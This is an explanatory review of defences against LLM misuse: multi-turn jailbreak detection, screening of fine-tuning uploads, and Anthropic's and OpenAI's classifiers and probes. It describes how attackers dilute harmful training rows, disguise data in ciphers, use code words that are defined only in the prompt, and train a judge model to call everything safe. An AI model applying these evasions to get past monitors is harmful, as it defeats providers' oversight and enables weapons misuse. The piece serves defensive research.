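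Goal and framing are also far from fully separated. For Llama 3, differences in framing account for 22% of the variation in the framing numbers, and differences in goal account for 18%. Farzam and colleagues argue that some overlap is necessary because not every goal makes sense in every framing. But the overlap may be why FrameShield often did worse on kinds of goal that were new to it. Its accuracy fell on five of the eight models and rose on three, and its best result, 94% on Qwen2.5, dropped to 65%.

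FrameShield's threshold is set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. That is too many for it to block prompts by itself, but it could serve as a first check, like the perplexity filter. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a provider has but an outside company selling a filter usually doesn't. Farzam and colleagues haven't released their prompts, so other researchers can't yet repeat the test exactly.

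### Scoring the conversation as a whole

FrameShield judges one prompt at a time, and so do most of the defences above. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes how poorly this can work in conversations. It examines circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to disrupt its internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. In earlier work, a range of single-prompt attacks succeeded against circuit breakers 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks, with up to ten turns, succeeded 54.2% of the time. A language model scored these attacks and was sometimes wrong, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the researchers confirmed several successes by hand.

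In a made-up example, a user asks for a forged sick note in four steps. A classifier estimates the probability that each message is harmful, and the provider flags any message scored above 0.5.

| Subject of the message | Score alone | Combined score so far |
|---|---|---|
| What a doctor's note usually contains | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| How clinics lay out their letters | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Two formal sentences about a back injury | 0.25 | 0.39 |
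| All of this in one letter, with a doctor's name | 0.35 | 0.61 |

No message comes near the threshold alone. The last column gives the probability that at least one message is harmful, treating the scores as independent:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This crosses the threshold at the fourth message. But the same formula gives 0.64 to a conversation of twenty messages about gardening that score 0.05 each, rating it as more suspicious than the forgery. Adding up scores penalises long conversations. The evidence of forgery is in how the messages fit together, so a detector has to read them together.

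*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) uses a simpler method. It scores every message in the history and keeps the highest score, on the theory that an attacker must at some point send a message that resembles an attack. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes multi-turn attacks in which the harmful intent "resides in no single message". If that is right, keeping the highest score will miss those attacks. It would also miss the sick note unless the provider lowered the threshold to 0.35 and accepted more false alarms.

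Llama Guard can take in a whole conversation, but Inan and colleagues built its training set from opening prompts and discarded the later turns. Later guard models vary widely in performance. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared them on conversations written by people, using AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case. Guessing would score 0.5. A small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, so even a high value doesn't guarantee a good detection rate at the very low false positive rates that providers need.

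Reading the whole conversation also takes more computation. A detector that rereads the history after each message processes n(n + 1)/2 messages over a conversation of n equally long messages, or 210 for a conversation of twenty. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that avoids much of this work by condensing each message into a short numerical summary and comparing the summaries, going back to the detail only where necessary. On 14,038 conversations, it reached an F1 of 0.94, against about 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, with half as many false positives. Hu and colleagues work for Zscaler, a security company, and measured these results themselves.

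A detector also has to recognise the forgery before the model finishes writing the letter, or it will be too late to prevent it. If a user starts a new session for every step, no single conversation contains the whole attempt, so the provider has to look across the whole account.

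## 2023 to 2024: fine-tuning services and the screening of training data

In 2023 OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune the models behind ChatGPT. A customer who can fine-tune a model can train it to stop refusing, instead of having to find a prompt that gets around its refusals. OpenAI added checks on the training data that resembled those providers already used on prompts, with a classifier that classified each piece of text separately as harmful or harmless.

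### What a fine-tuning service does

The customer prepares a file of prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. To sort complaints, for example, a company might upload 2,000 emails, each labeled with the right department. The provider then runs supervised fine-tuning on a copy of its safety-trained model. The developer used the same method to teach the model when to answer and when to refuse, but here the customer chooses the answers.

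Most customers have good reasons to fine-tune a model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) lists specialised knowledge, fixed output formats and distillation, which trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Some legitimate training data also looks strange, such as one of the paper's harmless test cases, which teaches a model to predict what proteins do.

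*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways a provider can try to stop a malicious customer. It can screen the customer's file before training, mix its own safety examples into the training, test the finished model, and filter prompts and answers once the customer starts using it. Halawi and colleagues thought these measures together could handle every attack on fine-tuning published by then.

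### Why training weakens refusals

This kind of training rewards the model only for imitating the rows in the customer's file and does nothing to preserve what it learned before. If the file contains no examples of harmful requests being refused, the model isn't penalized for losing its ability to refuse, and its weights shift to whatever best fits the rows. Rows with harmful answers directly train the model not to refuse. Few of them are needed, probably because the model can often already produce the forbidden answer and only has to stop declining.

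Halawi and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Qi and colleagues in which ten harmful examples were enough to undermine a model's safeguards. In December 2023, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues reported in *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* that fine-tuning on 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones could remove core safeguards from GPT-4. Their 15 examples taught the model to give slanted answers about a politician, which is a milder failure than help with weapons. But when they fine-tuned GPT-4 only on harmless data, it answered 81% of the harmful requests they tried, sometimes after slight rewording.

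Harmless data may have this effect because a typical instruction file contains only requests that the model should fulfil, so the model trains on hundreds of examples without a single refusal. A customer can therefore produce an unsafe model by accident, and screening for harmful rows can't prevent it because the file contains none.

Mixing safety examples into the training addresses this kind of forgetting. The provider minimises

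L_customer + λ · L_safety

where the first term measures how badly the model fits the customer's rows, the second measures how badly it fits harmful requests that the provider has paired with refusals, and λ sets how much the second counts. Forgetting to refuse now raises the total. The provider has to choose λ with some care, because too much weight on refusals could spoil the model for the customer's own task.

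### Scoring the upload row by row

OpenAI hasn't published full details of its screens, but Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, reconstructed their history from their own attempts and earlier ones. OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, apparently with no special screening. When it gave selected customers access to GPT-4 fine-tuning that November, a moderation classifier checked the rows of each upload and could block the job. OpenAI added a test of the fine-tuned model for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in the summer of 2024.

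If a classifier scores individual rows, the provider also needs a rule for deciding whether to reject the whole file. Halawi and colleagues describe the strictest possible rule, which rejects the file if a single row is flagged. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which instead refers to a file with "too many examples" that violate its policies.

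It is easy to see why a provider would prefer the looser rule. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless rows, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that an honest file of n rows contains at least one flagged row is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 0.1%, the chance of at least one false flag is 39% for a file of 500 rows and more than 99% for a file of 5,000. Rejecting files over a single flagged row would turn away nearly every customer with a large file. The provider therefore has to tolerate some flagged rows, usually by setting a limit on their share.

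### How dilution weakens the rule

A limit on the share depends on how many harmless rows surround the harmful ones. If a share s of the file is harmful and the classifier has detection rate d, it flags about

s · d + (1 − s) · f

of the rows. Suppose d is 99% and f is 0.1%. In a file of nothing but harmful rows, the classifier flags 99% of them. If harmful rows make up only 1% of a file, it flags about 1.1% of the file, although it still recognises harmful rows just as well. The harm doesn't shrink at the same rate, since a small number of harmful examples can be enough.

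The provider could lower the limit to, say, 0.5%, because only about 0.1% of the rows in a harmless file should be flagged. But the false positive rate varies by customer. A hospital's notes on overdoses or a security firm's reports on malware might well have 1% or 2% of their rows flagged, and the provider couldn't tell these customers from an attacker by the share alone. Limiting the number of flagged rows instead wouldn't solve the problem either, because a harmless file of 100,000 rows would produce about 100 flags at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Bowen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI kept its limit loose for this reason.

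They tested the screens with 30 fine-tuning jobs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In 24 of these, 0.5% to 2% of the rows contained answers to harmful questions, slanted political commentary or insecure code. The upload screen blocked one of the 24. The test of the finished model blocked another 11, including all eight jobs with answers to harmful questions. Of the 12 that passed, eight contained insecure code, and most of those had taught the model little, so the test had less to detect. The other four had given GPT-4o a strong political bias.

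Testing the finished model clearly worked better than screening the file, but the results were inconsistent. Four of the fine-tuning jobs used only book excerpts, and the test blocked three of them. Two of the four trained GPT-4o, and the test blocked one and passed the other. The blocks may have been correct, since training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. It is harder to explain why OpenAI's test blocked GPT-4o after training on book excerpts alone but passed it when a small part of the file was biased commentary.

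The test also depended on what the harmful rows looked like. OpenAI's system rejected a harmful dataset when Bowen and colleagues submitted it alone, but accepted an altered version that made up 2% of a larger file. GPT-4o refused 94% of their harmful test prompts before training on this file and 4% afterwards.

### What reached each check in the 2024 attack

Dilution leaves harmful rows in the training file, where a better classifier could find them. In June 2024, Halawi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning GPT-4 on data that passed OpenAI's screening could make it comply with concealed harmful requests. They worked within OpenAI's testing programme and reported their findings to the company more than 90 days before publishing. At the time, only trusted commercial partners could fine-tune GPT-4.

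| Check | What the check received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's upload screen | Harmful examples in plain words | 99% flagged, job rejected |
| OpenAI's upload screen | Harmful examples in disguise | Job accepted |
| Safety test of the finished model | 520 forbidden requests in plain words | 0% harmful answers |
| Output check | Answers to concealed requests, as the model wrote them | 4.2% flagged as harmful |
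| Output check | The same answers, restored to plain words | 99.4% flagged as harmful |

Of the three checks, OpenAI ran only the screening of uploaded data. Halawi and colleagues ran the safety test and the output check, using the original GPT-4 to judge the answers.

The upload screen worked very well on undisguised harmful text. It failed on the disguised file because this kind of classifier scores a row by its meaning, and it couldn't recover the meaning of the harmful rows. A stricter limit on flagged rows wouldn't have helped, because the classifier had no basis for flagging them.

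The safety test failed for a different reason. The fine-tuned model refused or answered a request depending on its form, and the test used only plain requests, which the model still refused. On these requests it looked slightly safer than the original GPT-4, which gave harmful answers to 0.6% of them. In a less careful version of the attack, the fine-tuned model answered 7.7% of the plain requests, which a provider could have noticed. Any fixed test has this weakness, because it covers only the kinds of input the tester thought of, and an attacker needs to find only one other kind.

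The provider's own safety examples have the same weakness. They would teach the model to refuse harmful requests written in plain words, which the fine-tuned model refused anyway. To teach it to refuse concealed requests, the provider would have to know how they were concealed.

The original GPT-4 hadn't learned the disguise, so the output check couldn't read the harmful answers, even though receiving the answers themselves should have made its task the easiest. Its 4.2% detection rate probably reflects little real detection. When Halawi and colleagues sent the concealed requests to a GPT-4 without the fine-tuning, the judge labelled nearly as many of the answers harmful (3.8%).

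All of these failures come from a gap in ability between the fine-tuned model and the detectors around it. Halawi and colleagues supported this explanation with a control in which they put the harmful answers into two disguises that GPT-4 already understood without fine-tuning, and the judge flagged more than 99% of them. They also tried the attack on GPT-3.5, which was too weak to learn the new disguise. So stronger models may be easier to misuse this way, but a provider can also use a stronger model as the detector.

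### Harmless-looking and normal-looking

The judge in the output check had only three labels, and it marked 4.2% of the concealed answers as harmful, 4.6% as refusals and the remaining 91.1% as "unclear". It therefore hadn't mistaken the unclear answers for ordinary, safe ones. A check that blocks only answers labelled harmful would let the unclear ones through, while a check that also blocks unclear answers would have caught nearly all the concealed answers.

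The attack looked harmless but unusual, so testing for harm and testing for unusual text could give different results. In February 2025, Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much this matters. They repeated the attack on GPT-4o using both of Halawi and colleagues' versions, one in which the concealed text looks like random letters and one in which it is readable but odd English. They then gave each exchange to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with one of two instructions. As a rule monitor, it had to decide whether the exchange broke OpenAI's published rules for its models. As a suspicion monitor, it had to decide whether the exchange was harmful, or so unusual that it might be an attempt to get around a safeguard.

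| Attack and subject of the questions | Flagged by the rule monitor | Blocked with the suspicion monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Random-looking text, copyright | 12.8% | 71.8% |
| Random-looking text, explosives | 19.7% | 67.2% |
| Readable text, copyright | 30.8% | 76.9% |
| Readable text, explosives | 32.8% | 65.6% |

The last column also counts questions that the model itself refused, and each row is based on only 39 or 61 questions. Still, asking about suspicion instead of rules at least doubled the share in every row.

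The suspicion monitor missed a surprising number of these exchanges, given that it couldn't read what the user had sent. Davies and colleagues asked it to explain its decisions and found three likely causes. Their instructions didn't define "suspicious". The monitor often failed to recognise that the model's very short answers were also disguised. It also tended to treat the instructions at the start of the conversation as trustworthy, although a malicious customer can write those himself. Even when it flagged an exchange correctly, it usually gave the wrong reason, that the model had failed to follow the requested format. This diagnosis is tentative because a model's account of its own decisions isn't always accurate. Davies and colleagues expect that a better monitor would flag nearly all of these exchanges, but they didn't build one.

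They also tried a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the rule monitor. It flagged far more of the exchanges, and its explanations showed that it had worked out the concealed requests in both versions, although it often still failed to read the model's answers. GPT-4 had failed to work out concealed requests in Halawi and colleagues' tests, even with 25 examples to learn from. A disguise that defeats one generation of detectors may therefore fail against the next.

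Blocking everything unusual would turn away some honest customers, and neither study measured this effect on real customers. Davies and colleagues' suspicion monitor made errors on about 2% of the prompts in one test collection and 3% in another, but they had used the same collections to refine its instructions. Many of those prompts sound dangerous but aren't. Honest fine-tuning customers may be harder to judge, because they often want a model for material that looks odd to outsiders, such as protein data or a company's internal codes. Halawi and colleagues considered rejecting all text that isn't English. That might stop the random-looking version of the attack, but it would miss the readable one and shut out customers who work in other languages.

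### Letting the fine-tuned model judge itself

The fine-tuned model can decode its own disguised answers, and the provider already has that model. When Halawi and colleagues asked the fine-tuned GPT-4 whether these answers were harmful, it flagged 99.2% of them, while the original GPT-4 flagged 4.2%.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of the answers were harmful and a judge that called every answer harmful would have scored even higher. Halawi and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model judge answers from an earlier stage of its training, when only about a quarter of its answers to concealed requests were harmful. Its verdicts agreed 95% of the time with the original GPT-4's verdicts on the same answers in plain words. The paper doesn't make clear whether this comparison covered all of the answers to concealed requests from that stage. If it did, it is much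 better evidence that the model can tell harmful answers from refusals.

The more serious objection is that the attacker trained the judge. Halawi and colleagues point out that he could also train it to refuse any safety evaluation the provider asks for, and he could presumably train it to declare everything safe. Testing the judge beforehand on labeled text offers limited reassurance, because the same model had just passed a safety test in plain words while behaving quite differently on concealed requests.

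A provider can still make some use of such a judge by acting on its flags and giving almost no weight to its clean verdicts. An attacker has little reason to train a model to flag his own misuse, so a flag is real evidence of it.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* compared self-judgement with three other detectors in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, with seven disguises and also for several honest purposes.

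| Detector | Concealed harmful requests detected | Accuracy on honestly fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% to 0.2% | 66% to 99.8% |
| A separate Claude model, told to watch for disguised text | 46% to 100% | 83% to 99.7% |
| The fine-tuned model judging requests to itself | 87% to 99.9% | 86% to 99.9% |
| Linear probe on the fine-tuned model | 97% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

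The moderation classifier, which judges a text by its meaning, caught almost nothing. The separate Claude model and the self-judging model were explicitly told to reject disguised messages, so their scores partly measure how well they detected disguises rather than harm. None of the fine-tuned models had learned to deceive its provider, so the self-judgement figures apply only to judges that had not been tampered with.

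The linear probe also depends on a model that the attacker has trained, but it reads the model's internal activity instead of prompting it for a judgment. Halawi and colleagues suggested this in 2024, arguing that a model can't discuss bombs or drugs without representing them internally in some form, but they couldn't test it because OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights private. The 2025 results support the idea, provided that the probe's training data includes some disguised examples. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on disguised text. Adding a single family of disguised examples improved it greatly, and it then also worked on a family it had never seen. Nobody in the study tried to train a model whose internal activity would mislead the probe, so its resistance to an adaptive attack is unknown.

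The separate Claude model and the self-judging model both did worst on the two disguises in readable English. Claude caught 46% of the requests in one and 81% in the other, but every request in the remaining five. The two readable disguises still produced rather odd English, and Davies and colleagues had by then built training examples that look normal as well as harmless.

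## 2025 to 2026: classifiers that read the whole exchange

A guard model can learn only from the examples its developer has, and Llama Guard's training data included very few about weapons. Anthropic tried to overcome this shortage by having language models write the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the result. A year later, Anthropic published a redesign that judges the prompt and the answer together and uses far less compute.

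Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Building such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice usually can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is therefore of little use to a novice, who needs detailed and reliable answers to nearly every question.

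### Training on examples that a model wrote

The process starts with a constitution, a list in plain English of what to block and what to allow. The one for chemical weapons blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines. Listing what is allowed limits false alarms, because a classifier could otherwise learn to treat any mention of chemistry as suspicious.

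Next, a language model without refusal training writes questions for the entries in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to those questions. Another model removes any refusals. Programs create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. Contractors contribute ordinary harmless prompts. Sharma and colleagues found that more training data, more kinds of rewriting and larger classifiers generally improved the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

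Unlike Llama Guard's policy, Anthropic's constitution shapes only the training data, so a change of rules means generating new examples and retraining.

The system has an input classifier, which reads the prompt, and an output classifier, which reads only the answer. The input classifier looks for forbidden questions. It also looks for attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

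The output classifier has to work while the main model is still writing. Chat assistants show an answer as they produce it, so a check at the end would come too late. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Training minimises

λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − pₜ) if it isn't, so confident mistakes are expensive. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which helps to prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

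The system can't take back a decision to stop, so whether it has stopped an answer depends on the highest estimate so far. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced pₜ with this running maximum during training. They also checked whether the system stopped soon enough. In 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 answers revealed harmful information before the output classifier stopped them.

### The first tests

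Anthropic's two best-known results from 2025 come from different versions of the system. The company invited outside attackers to test a prototype, offering prizes of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An automated grader scored each answer against a list of points drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score. No participant found a single method that got answers to all ten questions.

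But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refuses that much will stop many attacks for that reason alone, and no company could sell it.

The bounty also uncovered a programming error outside the classifiers. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

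To make a version that Anthropic could deploy, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers, expanded the list of harmless topics and covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifiers reduced the share of these prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance.

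The fall from 86% to 4.4% is too large to be an artefact, but the 86% is high partly because Sharma and colleagues discarded prompts that failed even against a model without refusal training. They also used their collection of jailbreaks to set the classifiers' thresholds, which may have made the 4.4% slightly too low. The share of harmless requests refused also depends on how much the constitution covers. When they applied the same method to the prototype's broader set of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

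### A week of public attacks

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic rated another of the four jailbreaks as borderline universal, because its author had to supply parts of one answer himself and rework the prompt for several questions. Some of the most successful methods disguised the answer so that the output classifier wouldn't recognise it.

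Anthropic argues that this test was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering them. Both points are fair, but the participants had only a week, and a determined group could take months. Also, once one person finds a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it.

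### Why separate judgements left gaps

In the 2025 system, the input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier checked only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper on the redesign, describes two kinds of attack that exploit this separation. One scatters a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text and has the model reassemble it. The other gets the model to answer in substitute terms that are explained only in the prompt.

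Suppose a prompt establishes that "the garden" means an office safe and "the guests" means security guards. An answer explaining how to tidy the garden before the guests arrive is then about a burglary. Even a perfect output classifier couldn't detect this, because the answer alone doesn't contain the evidence. The fine-tuning attack of 2024 defeated its judge in a similar way, but the key to its code was in the model's weights, whereas here the key is in the prompt, where a detector can read it.

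Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that led to it. It first classifies the prompt alone, then the answer in context as the model generates it, a batch of tokens at a time. The change needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. It should also help against requests split into scattered pieces, since the model often reassembles the pieces in its answer.

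Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack its systems, this time by trying to get answers to eight questions. It counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if the method got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a rebuilt version of the old system, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by slightly more than half.

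Two is a very small number, though. At the old rate, attackers would have found 13 × 226/695, or about 4.2, in 226,000 queries. If discoveries are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding two or fewer is

e^(−4.2) · (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) ≈ 0.21

A classifier no better than the old system would therefore have done at least this well about 21% of the time. The old rate is uncertain because it rests on only 13 discoveries, and accounting for this uncertainty raises the figure to about 25%.

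The exchange classifier also judged answers with a larger model than the old output classifier had used. This is why it took 50% more compute to run, and some of the improvement may come from the larger model. The two systems guarded different versions of Claude, although Anthropic doubts that this mattered much. The best argument for reading the whole exchange is that some answers are harmful only in context, as in the garden example. The red-teaming result is consistent with this argument but would be weak evidence alone.

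### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the cost, Anthropic built a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and the small one passes on a share r, the average cost is

c₁ + r · c₂

In Anthropic's cascade, the small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one and passed about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used, on average, about 43% as much compute as running the large classifier on all traffic, and 77% of the cascade's compute went to the small classifier.

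Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because a flag only sends the exchange to the large classifier, but an attack the small classifier misses is not checked again. If the small classifier catches 98% of attacks and the large one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%, and improving the large classifier cannot raise the total above 98%. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from the company's own red-teaming.

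Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and the cascade used 5.4 times less compute. More than half of that saving came from the newer large classifier, which used three times less compute even without the cascade. The small classifier still had to run on everything, so the obvious way to save more was to replace it with something that needed less compute.

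### Probes that average over several tokens

A linear probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activity that the probe reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with only four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

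At token t, the probe multiplies the model's internal activity ψₜ by a list of learned weights W and adds a constant b. The result is a logit, a score that the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, and higher logits mean that harm is more likely. But a single odd token can produce a very high logit in a harmless answer. In training, Anthropic therefore averages the logits over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

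z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σₖ (Wᵀψₜ₋ₖ + b), summed over k from 0 to M − 1.

Because the probe averages logits over a window, it responds more to sustained evidence than to isolated spikes. Suppose the window is four tokens long. If the logits are −4, −4, 6 and −4, the third token alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average of −1.5 gives only 18%. Logits of 2, 3, 2 and 3 average 2.5, which gives 92%.

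As in perplexity filtering, a window that is too long dilutes a short harmful passage, but one that is too short gives a single strange token too much influence. Anthropic got the best results with a window of about 16 tokens. In deployment, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it only has to store one number.

Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raises another difficulty. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same polite introduction, yet the training label applies to the whole answer. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give that introduction a 50% probability of harm. Anthropic instead weights the loss at each token by

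wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all scored positions in the answer and τ controls how unequal the weights are. The tokens that the probe considers most suspicious now count most. In a harmful answer, the probe can rate the introduction as safe at little cost, provided it recognises the harmful part later. In a harmless answer, any confident alarm gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty. This matches how the system works in use, where one alarm can stop an answer.

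Anthropic compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks it hadn't used in training. It set each detector to refuse 0.1% of prompts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With the probe, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than with the small classifier and almost as low as with the large one. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which is a problem for chemists and biologists.

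A weighted average of the probe's and the large classifier's logits worked better than either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic chose the weights using the same exchanges it tested on, but equal weights did almost as well, so that choice probably had little effect on the result.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account for general readers, also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal activity. This is plausible for an attacker who can only send prompts, but it isn't guaranteed, since the random-looking strings that Ball and colleagues studied did shift a model's internal activity.

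### How much better is the complete system?

In the final system, the probe replaces the small classifier. For the roughly 5.5% of exchanges that it passes on, the system decides by a weighted average of the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. It uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 29 times less than the old system, or roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the main model.

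| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative cost | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first system. The table gives a fairer comparison because it uses a version of the old design rebuilt with similar settings, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third, which is much less impressive than the reduction in compute. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

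Even at a rate of 0.05%, at least four in five flags would be wrong if 100 exchanges in a million were malicious, as in the earlier example.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This is encouraging, but the number of queries was again small. At the old system's rate, red-teamers would find an average of about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or fewer about 12% of the time. Four of the old system's 13 vulnerabilities got answers to all eight questions. At that rate, a test of this size would find no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time, even if the new system were no better.

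The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence. They had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and at the old rate they would have had between 18 and 19. Allowing for the uncertainty in both rates, a difference this large in their favour would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The calculation is rough because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the prizes between tests. The queries also aren't independent, because one participant may send thousands and report several versions of the same idea.

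Bounty programmes can also miss universal jailbreaks. No participant found one against the cascade that had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and what *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls substantial effort. Anthropic doesn't report whether these experts also attacked the final system. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, other researchers published an automated attack on deployed classifiers.

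### What a disguise costs the attacker

A jailbreak that gets past every classifier may still produce a poor answer, because a model that has to reassemble a scattered question and disguise its answer must do so while working on the task itself. Anthropic measured this effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when they were asked plainly, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

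Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the losses are larger than they look from these scores. The model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the milder attack and about 15% under the more damaging one. On dangerous subjects, losses this large could make a jailbreak useless to a novice, who wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

Small losses also accumulate over a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assume that a jailbreak gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

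0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a project of ten steps, the chance of completing all of them falls from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to about 7% (0.77¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues stress that the numbers are only illustrative. A real attacker could ask follow-up questions and recover from some mistakes, and the steps wouldn't be equally difficult.

A provider can't count on this protection, because the loss of ability varies widely between attacks. Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability, and OpenAI has already found one that preserves nearly all of it. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes a search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the best jailbreak from this search, compared with 83.6% without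 it. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

### Tests of deployed models in 2026

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 have much in common with Anthropic's. For Sol and Terra, two of the three models in the family, classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect signs of harm in a high-risk area, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue, so a false alarm may cause only a short delay. A fast classifier also detects conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model that reasons about whether the content breaks the rules. This fast classifier only identifies the subject, unlike Anthropic's probe, which looks for harm from the start.

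OpenAI tested its monitors on deliberately difficult examples, so the results probably understate how well they detect ordinary misuse.

| Subject | Detected from the prompt | Detected from the answer | Detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
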